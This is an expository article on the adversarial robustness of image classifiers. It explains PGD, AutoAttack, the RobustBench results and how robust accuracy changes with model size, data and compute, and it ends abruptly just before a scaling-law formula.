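# Robustness of larger adversarially trained image classifiers to bigger perturbation budgets and stronger attacks

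## Adversarial training and the two ways a test can exceed it

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are accurate on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows a network's weights can usually make it return the wrong label by changing a photograph in a way too faint for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) credits Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with first showing that deep networks have this weakness.

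Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. It trains the network on images that an attack has altered, within a fixed limit, to make the network's error as large as possible. The resulting classifiers withstand many attacks of the size they were trained for, and larger classifiers generally withstand more of them. It is less clear how much of that advantage remains when the test is harder than the training. A tester can make the test harder by allowing bigger changes to the images, or by searching more thoroughly among changes of the same size. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

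### Budgets and norms

The network receives each picture as a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, are 32 × 32 pixels, so each has 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its pictures have 150,528 numbers each at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. Each number ranges from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales this range to 0 to 1.

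The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make to an image. A norm measures the size of a change by reducing the changes to individual color values to a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attack shift every value in the image at once by up to 8 brightness levels, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. With a budget of 4/255, the range is 96 to 104.

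The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within that ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Researchers train models for each norm and for combinations of norms. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) include one trained for ℓ1 robustness, one for ℓ∞, and one for all three norms together. From here on, a budget without a named norm is an ℓ∞ budget.

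### The training objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the change to the picture. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The inner part finds, for each picture, the permitted change with the highest loss. The outer part finds the weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If that average were close to zero, no change within the budget could fool the network. The formula does not include changes outside the budget.

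Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers approximate the solution with an attack. For each batch of training pictures, the trainer runs the attack, replaces the pictures with their attacked versions, and updates the weights as in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues justify this replacement with Danskin's theorem. Under the theorem, the gradient at an inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the attack finds only approximate maxima and the networks are not smooth functions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their training runs.

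The attack they chose is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

At each step, PGD computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. It uses only the gradient's sign, moving each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size ε.

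For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the 0–255 scale. Suppose one red value is 100 in the original picture and the random start puts it at 103. With gradient signs made up for illustration, the run might go like this:

| Step | Sign of gradient | Value after the move | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
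| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 4 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 5 | + | 108 | 108 |
| 6 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 7 | + | 110 | 108 |

The sign can flip, as in step 4, because the gradient depends on the whole picture and the other 3,071 numbers have been changing too. Seven steps of 2 can move a value at most 14 levels, which is too few to cross the 16-level permitted range from edge to edge, but twenty steps are enough. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten-step PGD takes roughly eleven times as much compute as ordinary training.

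Many of the models in later sections use a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, which trains on the clean picture and adds a penalty for the largest shift in predicted probabilities that a permitted change to the picture can cause. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports that TRADES raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.80% to 51.91% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.85% to 82.74%.

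### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

The true robust accuracy of a classifier is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. The robust accuracy that researchers report is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack.

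If an attack finds a permitted change that flips the predicted label, the network is not robust on that image, but if it finds none, it may have missed one that exists. Reported robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true value, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for a model they published in 2020, far above what stronger attacks later found. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), lowered the figure to 18.5%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then reran one of the four attacks with 30 random restarts instead of the usual single restart and got 7.4%, though the true value could be lower still.

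Mathematical certificates prove that no permitted change to certain images can fool the classifier. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. The lower bound is often very loose, but occasionally the two nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that had a proven lower bound of 93.32%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Bounds this close are rarely available for the large models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so readers have to rely on the attack figure.

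### A larger budget and a stronger attack

Raising the test budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lets each number in the image take 33 values instead of 17. Every image permitted under the smaller budget is still permitted, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The training objective did not cover the added images, so the model may resist some of them, but it was not trained to.

A stronger attack at the same budget doesn't change the set of allowed pictures or the model's true robust accuracy. It only lowers the estimate of that accuracy, bringing it closer to the true value. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. At its training budget, its estimated robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, and the lowest of these is the best estimate.

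Their MNIST model held up against a stronger attack but not against a larger perturbation budget. They trained it at a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it at that budget, robust accuracy fell from the reported 89.62% to 88.50%, so the original attack had missed very little. When Mądry and colleagues raised the test budget slightly above 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply.

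The opposite failure is more common in the literature. A wide ResNet by Wang and Zhang (2019), trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 26.93% at the same budget. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the model's robust accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed 26.93%. It could still easily appear to pass a test at the larger budget if the tester used the attack that produced the 66.9% figure.

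Mądry and colleagues give an extreme example. An earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, measured with FGSM alone. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attack turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier must give all those grey pictures the same label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most a tenth of them. The 70% reflected the weakness of FGSM. Accuracy at a larger budget is therefore reliable only if the attack used to measure it is strong, and comparisons across budgets that use only PGD deserve some suspicion.

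Even a large network can lose accuracy when the attack gets stronger. Gowal and colleagues trained a network of 267 million parameters with a method called MART and measured 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20. Accuracy fell to 60.63% under their stronger suite of attacks at the same perturbation budget. They attributed the drop to gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead the attack.

### RobustBench and the model families

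Most comparisons of robust classifiers now use RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It tests every model with AutoAttack at fixed ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. These budgets come from earlier work, which chose them to be small enough that an image's true label should not change. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, use random components or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such designs tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model more robust.

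Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard and 30 on the ImageNet one. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44% and 46.69%. They also pay for it on clean pictures, where they trail ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture by 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet, on average. In the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software, the best entries reach 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.68% on ImageNet, while the ordinarily trained networks sit at 0.00% on both. (Bunzel has a higher top figure for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, for a model that those tables list at 73.10%.)

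Each RobustBench leaderboard uses a single perturbation budget, so RobustBench provides a lot of evidence about stronger attacks but none about larger budgets. This gap matters because the ranking of models can depend on the budget. Liu and colleagues describe two benchmarks that disagreed on whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, and attribute the disagreement to the benchmarks' different budgets. They propose plotting robust accuracy against the budget, as a robustness curve.

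Four families of network are common in this research. The standard choice on CIFAR-10 is the wide ResNet (WRN), a convolutional network named by its depth and width. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design. It has 36 million parameters, compared with 186 million for WRN-34-20 and 267 million for WRN-70-16. On ImageNet, researchers have moved to newer designs. The vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and uses an operation called self-attention to exchange information between all of them. The Swin Transformer restricts self-attention to local windows and merges patches in deeper layers, so it works from fine detail up to the whole image. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that uses many design choices from transformers. A letter after the name gives the size, as in Swin-B (base) and Swin-L (large).

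### Three senses of "larger"

Robustness plausibly needs a bigger network. An ordinary classifier has to draw a boundary between points, one for each image, but a robust one also has to keep that boundary outside a box around each point, which may make it much more intricate. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, even though the same networks learned well from clean images. The worst-case loss fell as they widened the networks.

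"Larger" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation spent on training, and published models tend to grow in all three together. RobustBench lists three WRN-70-16 models with robust accuracies of 57.14%, 65.87% and 70.69%. The first was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the second also used about 500,000 images from the web, and the third comes from a later recipe that adds images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their robust accuracy varies by more than 13 points even though they have nearly the same number of parameters. The much smaller WRN-28-10 reaches 67.31% with the later recipe, which is higher than the WRN-70-16 trained with web images.

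Computation is also hard to hold fixed. In the basic setup of Gowal and colleagues, without extra data, a WRN-28-10 reached its peak accuracy after an hour and a quarter and a WRN-70-16 after four hours. Comparisons across papers mix the effects of all these factors. Croce and Hein compared the defences they had tested in 2020 and remarked that larger models did not imply better robustness. At the top of their CIFAR-10 list, a WRN-28-10 scored 59.53%, while a WRN-106-8, nearly four times as deep, scored 56.03%. The two came from different papers with different training methods, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of size. That requires models that share their data and recipe and differ only in the network.

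## What makes AutoAttack stronger than PGD

A weak attack can make a comparison between two models misleading, even if they differ only in size. Until 2020, the attack used was usually PGD, which misses many adversarial examples however long it runs. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested one of their CIFAR-10 models against several attacks at 8/255. A single run of 1,000 PGD steps left the model with 56.15% robust accuracy, and 50-step PGD restarted from 1,000 random points left it with 55.37%. AutoAttack left it with 50.88%, so on more than 4% of the test images it found an adversarial example that 1,000 restarts of PGD had missed.

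Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, traced PGD's failures mainly to its fixed step size and its loss function. They replaced both, then added two existing attacks that search in other ways.

### The step size

PGD moves pixel values by the same amount at every step, without checking whether the loss is still rising. Large steps cross the permitted range quickly but overshoot near a peak of the loss, while small steps climb accurately but may end on a minor peak close to the starting point. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps gave no better results. The number of steps, such as the 20 in PGD-20, is therefore a poor guide to the attack's strength.

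Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε. At a budget of 8/255 that is 16 brightness levels, the full width of the permitted range. Each update combines three quarters of the newly computed move with one quarter of the previous one, which keeps the search from swinging back and forth. At set checkpoints APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

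- Fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step size there.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best image it has found so far. The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on, falling at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. At the first checkpoint, the step size stays at 16 levels only if at least 17 of the 22 updates raised the loss. Halving it at every checkpoint would reduce it to a sixteenth of a level. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

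Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using the usual loss function throughout. APGD beat all six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the strongest. A better step size therefore lowered average robust accuracy by less than one point, so it doesn't explain most of the difference between PGD and AutoAttack.

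### Where the cross-entropy loss fails

The usual loss is cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class i a score z<sub>i</sub>, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities p<sub>i</sub>. For an image with correct class y, the loss and its gradient are:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

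When the model is confident, p<sub>y</sub> is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term of the gradient is small.

Suppose there are three classes with logits 5, 4 and 1, and the first is correct. The probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and the gradient is large enough to use. If we multiply all the logits by 100, the classifier makes the same decisions, because the order of the logits has not changed. But the probability of the second class falls to about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, and the gradient becomes tiny too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic even a gradient this small would work. A computer, however, has limited precision and rounds such numbers to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not change the pixels.

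Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and APGD with cross-entropy lowered that only to 79.67%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, PGD lowered accuracy much further. AutoAttack put the model's robust accuracy at 40.22%.

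The Atzmon model is an example of gradient masking, which training can produce unintentionally. One form is vanishing gradients. In another, the loss is so uneven around an image that the local gradient points away from the nearest adversarial example.

Cross-entropy has a further weakness, unrelated to rounding. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attack succeeds only if another class has a higher probability. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of one image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival has 20.24%, so the classifier is still right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and a wrong class has 57.45%, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 1.057. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore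 choose the first version and fail.

### The DLR loss

One remedy is a loss that Carlini and Wagner had already proposed, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. But it still scales with the logits. In the three-class example it is −1, and multiplying the logits by 100 makes it −100, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient.

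Croce and Hein removed the scale by dividing by another difference between logits. They named the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{a - c}$$

Here r is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and a and c are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For a correctly classified image with logits 5, 4 and 1, the DLR is (4 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.25. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −100/400, which is also −0.25, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the DLR either. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the image is correctly classified. It is 0 when r equals the correct class's logit and positive when r is larger.

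Changing the loss had a much larger effect than changing the step size. Across the same 43 models, average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the attack was up to 21 points weaker with the Carlini–Wagner loss than with DLR, and never more than 5 points stronger.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which aims at one chosen wrong class t at a time:

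$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{a - \tfrac{1}{2}(c + d)}$$

Here d is the fourth-highest logit. The denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits because the target class may itself be ranked third. In that case, the old denominator would make the loss for a correctly classified image a constant −1, with zero gradient.

AutoAttack runs the targeted attack on the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting one class at a time helps when the easiest class to reach is not the wrong class with the highest logit at the start. Croce and Hein compared the targeted attack with five restarts of the untargeted one on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack was stronger on 35. For one CIFAR-10 model, by Kim and Wang, it lowered robust accuracy from 48.41%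 to 35.93%.

### FAB, Square and the rule for combining attacks

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that flips the label, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. FAB succeeds if the change it finds fits the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves the image towards it. The original version needs the gradient of every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine classes in turn.

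Square Attack uses only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients, so masked gradients do not affect it. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes it as a random search that picks square patches of the image and changes the pixel values there by as much as the budget allows. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the measured robust accuracy can be much lower than under any single attack. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 30%. Croce and colleagues run the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that no earlier attack has fooled, which saves time without changing the result.

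The survey by Croce and Hein gives each attack's result separately. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four CIFAR-10 models from the survey: one each by Atzmon et al., Kim and Wang, and Xiao et al., plus a WRN-28-10 that Carmon et al. trained with extra data in 2019. The perturbation budget is 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
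|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the Carmon model, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD lowers robust accuracy by only 0.01 points. That is typical of adversarially trained networks without gradient masking. The other attacks matter when the gradients are unreliable. On the Xiao model, for example, the black-box attack Square succeeded on more images than either version of APGD, while FAB succeeded on none.

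All this takes a lot of computation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) counts 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network for an image that survives every attack, 5,000 of them from Square. PGD-20 needs about 40. This is one reason many papers still use PGD for secondary experiments, including tests at unusual perturbation budgets.

### The 2020 survey

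Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of the 49 classifiers without random components. For the other one, its figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 models and more than 30 points for eight.

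Models trained with ordinary adversarial training remained fairly robust under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model was 3.00 points below its published figure, and similar models by Engstrom and colleagues and by Rice and colleagues fell by 4.04 and 4.58 points. Some newer defences presented as improvements on adversarial training were far less robust than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model.

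No single attack would have been enough for the survey. Targeted APGD with DLR was the most dependable. Alone, it found lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 45 of the 49 models, and it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. APGD with cross-entropy was less reliable: it left a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues at 89.48% robust accuracy, which targeted DLR reduced to zero.

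These results describe the literature as of 2020. AutoAttack has since become routine, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. A newly published model is therefore much less likely to lose 30 points of robust accuracy when someone else tests it. Smaller discrepancies remain because some researchers shorten the procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB and cuts the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and it reports robust accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same models. This difference is small compared with PGD's errors, but it is enough to change the ranking of large models with similar scores.

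### Whether AutoAttack is strong enough

AutoAttack, like PGD, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Researchers have run further attacks alongside it to look for any remaining overestimate.

Gowal and colleagues use the MultiTargeted attack, which targets other classes one at a time. On the RobustBench leaderboard, adding it to AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 65.88% to 65.87% and that of a later model with the same architecture from 66.58% to 66.56%. The largest drop among the top three entries at the time was 0.06 points, for a WRN-106-16. Addepalli and colleagues ran the same check on four WRN-34-10 models, two for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy fell by 0.01 to 0.02 points. Among the nine attacks they ran on their smaller network, the next strongest after AutoAttack left robust accuracy at 50.90%, compared with 50.88% for AutoAttack.

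Such close agreement on CIFAR-10 is not very surprising, since AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes there. On ImageNet it tries only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, out of 999. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. Suppose one wrong class is 2 units behind the correct one and gains 1 unit on it for each unit of change to the image, while another is 6 units behind but gains 4. The second class needs a smaller change to overtake the correct one, 1.5 units rather than 2, but it ranks lower by logit.

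MALT, the attack of Melamed and colleagues, corrects for this. For each of the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, it divides the gap between that logit and the correct class's logit by the rate at which the gap closes, measured by the gradient. It then runs APGD with targeted DLR on the nine classes with the smallest ratios. The calculation would be exact for a linear network. For real networks, it assumes that the gradient changes little over the short distance to an adversarial example, which Melamed and colleagues' measurements on a Swin-L and a WRN-28-10 roughly support. On one ImageNet image where AutoAttack had failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the class that ranked 52nd by logit.

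MALT fooled the classifier on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more. The large ImageNet models lost very little, however:

| Model (ImageNet, 4/255) | AutoAttack | MALT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | −0.06 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | −0.06 |
| ConvNeXt-L with altered first layers | 57.96% | 57.94% | −0.02 |
| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | −0.02 |
| ConvNeXt-B with altered first layers | 56.52% | 56.48% | −0.04 |

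With 5,000 test images, 0.06 points is three images. On CIFAR-100, the drops for four wide ResNets ranged from zero to 0.07 points. Extending the search on Swin-L from 100 candidate classes to all 1,000 found nothing more. MALT's practical advantage is speed, as it ran about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet. But it relies entirely on gradients, so it doesn't protect against the kind of gradient masking that Square can expose.

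SDM, a 2026 attack by Liu, Hu and colleagues, first lowers the probability of the correct class and then, in later stages, raises that of the strongest wrong class by lowering the probabilities of competing classes. Liu, Hu and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier gradient attacks with less computation. Their argument against cross-entropy applies fully to PGD but much less to AutoAttack, because AutoAttack's DLR loss already compares the correct class with competing classes.

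Black-box attacks, which don't use the target network's weights, provide another check. If one succeeded more often than AutoAttack, the network's gradients would probably be a poor guide to finding adversarial changes. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Some compute the change on a substitute network and apply it to the target, and others query the target repeatedly. At 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images. The best black-box attack, Square by itself with 1,000 queries, succeeded on about 16%.

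Djilani and colleagues then tested whether the black-box attacks were weak only because they had too little computation. With the perturbation budget raised to 16/255, five times as many iterations increased the success rates of the nine substitute-network attacks on the ResNet-50 by between 0.1 and 3.1 points. On Swin-L, the same increase changed success rates by less than 0.7 points, and some of them fell. Doubling the queries raised the success rate of BASES, a query attack, from 13.76% to 14.05% on the ResNet-50. The other query attack, TREMBA, rose from 32.67% to 37.79% on the ResNet-50 and from 16.41% to 20.46% on Swin-L, so it had evidently not reached its limit. They call the effect of extra queries negligible, which does not fit the TREMBA results. At 4/255, however, even four times the usual computation brought TREMBA only to 5.24% on the ResNet-50, far below AutoAttack.

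The failure of black-box attacks is evidence against serious gradient masking in these models, but it cannot show that AutoAttack finds every adversarial example, because black-box attacks work with less information. Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack based on the same reasoning. It appears whenever Square, a black-box attack, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. When they introduced the warning, it flagged only one leaderboard entry, the Xiao model.

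## Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10: what size buys at the training budget

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 classifies 44.04% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. The wide ResNet at the top of RobustBench's list reaches 73.71%. Both figures are for a perturbation budget of 8/255, the same as in training, so they don't measure robustness to larger perturbations. The newer network is much larger, but it was also trained on far more images and with a better recipe.

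### Depth and width

Mądry and colleagues had found that the worst-case loss fell as they widened their networks. Gowal and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 that varied both depth and width. They trained twelve sizes of wide ResNet using ordinary adversarial training with ten-step PGD, first on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and then with 500,000 extra images from the web. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at 8/255, without and then with the web images, against an attack that combined AutoAttack's two versions of APGD with MultiTargeted.

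| Depth | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 / 58.41 | 51.79 / 59.81 | 51.78 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 / 58.52 | 51.12 / 59.61 | 52.91 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 / 59.47 | 52.18 / 60.44 | 53.19 / 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 / 59.40 | 52.74 / 60.56 | 53.24 / 61.14 |

Neighbouring cells in the table are too close to rank. Ten training runs of WRN-28-10 varied by about a quarter of a point either way, and each of the other cells comes from the better of just two runs. Going from WRN-28-10, the smallest network, to WRN-46-20, the largest, gives a clear gain of 2.44 points without the web images and 2.73 with them. WRN-46-20 has about seven times as many parameters, because the parameter count of a wide ResNet grows roughly with its depth and with the square of its width. Adding the web images added 7.61 points for the smallest network and 7.90 for the largest, about three times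 the gain from the increase in size.

Depth seems to be a slightly better use of parameters than width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 are about the same size and both took about five hours to train, but the deeper WRN-46-15 scored 0.96 points higher without the web images and 0.66 points higher with them.

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, after this experiment. Their improved recipe combined TRADES, a running average of the model's weights, a smoother activation function and more weight on the web images. They also applied it to WRN-28-10, so the effect of the recipe can be separated from that of size. The best earlier WRN-28-10, by Carmon and colleagues, had 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack. The new recipe raised this by 3.27 points to 62.80% at the same size, and moving to WRN-70-16 added another 3.08 points, for 65.88%.

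Three later papers on the RobustBench list also trained both of these networks, each using the same source and amount of additional data for both: *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. The table shows each trained network's lowest robust accuracy under any attack on the list.

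| Added training images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 from the web (Gowal and colleagues) | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.11 |
| 1 million generated (*Fixing Data Augmentation*) | 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.47 |
| 1 million generated (*Robustness and Accuracy*) | 61.04% | 63.35% | 2.31 |
| 100 million generated (*Improving Robustness*) | 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.72 |

A sevenfold increase in parameters therefore added between 2.3 and 3.5 points at the training budget. *Fixing Data Augmentation* also includes a WRN-106-16, which is about 50% deeper than WRN-70-16 but gained only 0.38 points over it.

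More images do not always help either. When Gowal and colleagues collected their own web images, WRN-28-10 reached 57.29% robust accuracy with 200,000 of them, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They had picked the images that an ordinary classifier assigned most confidently to a CIFAR-10 class, so the larger sets included less typical pictures. Without web images, doubling the training from 200 to 400 passes through the data also lowered robust accuracy, by 0.64 points, an effect known as robust overfitting.

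### More computation with little new data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how far extra computation alone could raise robust accuracy. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 in four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of PGD steps and the length of training, and gave some of the networks a million generated images. They measured computation in FLOPs, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. After sorting the runs into 19 bins by FLOPs, they took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each bin and fitted a power law:

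$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

The exponent is so small that doubling the computation multiplies robust accuracy by only 2<sup>0.01</sup>, or about 1.007, which raises 60% to 60.4%. Ten times the computation would raise it to 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about five million times as much. That last figure is very uncertain because the published exponent is rounded to one digit. An exponent of 0.015 would make it about thirty thousand, and 0.005 would make it more than twenty trillion.

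Their best network reached 60.14%. They also tried to reproduce a WRN-70-16 with a published robust accuracy of 63.58%, but got 59.92% with what they believed to be the same settings. Repeated checks of the code did not close the gap. Unidentified details of the training code therefore mattered about as much as a sevenfold difference in size, so there is good reason to distrust size comparisons between papers.

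Debenedetti and colleagues also noticed that network size mattered more when generated images were available. The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging, which strongly affected results without those images, mattered less. But a million generated images is few by later standards, so their power law mostly describes what happens when computation grows and the supply of new images does not.

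### A formula for size, data and data quality

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) increased the amount of training data as well as model size. The study trained eight wide ResNets, from WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to WRN-82-16 with 316 million. The training images came from seven versions of image generators, four of which supplied up to 100 million images each and the other three up to 30 million each. Nearly every run used each image only once, so training for more steps meant using more images. All the networks used TRADES with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

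They compared the generators using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Zero means a perfect match. Their best generator had an FID of 1.65 and their worst 35.54.

They then fitted the loss on attacked test images as a function of the number of parameters N, the number of training images D, and the FID. With the fitted constants filled in, the formula is:

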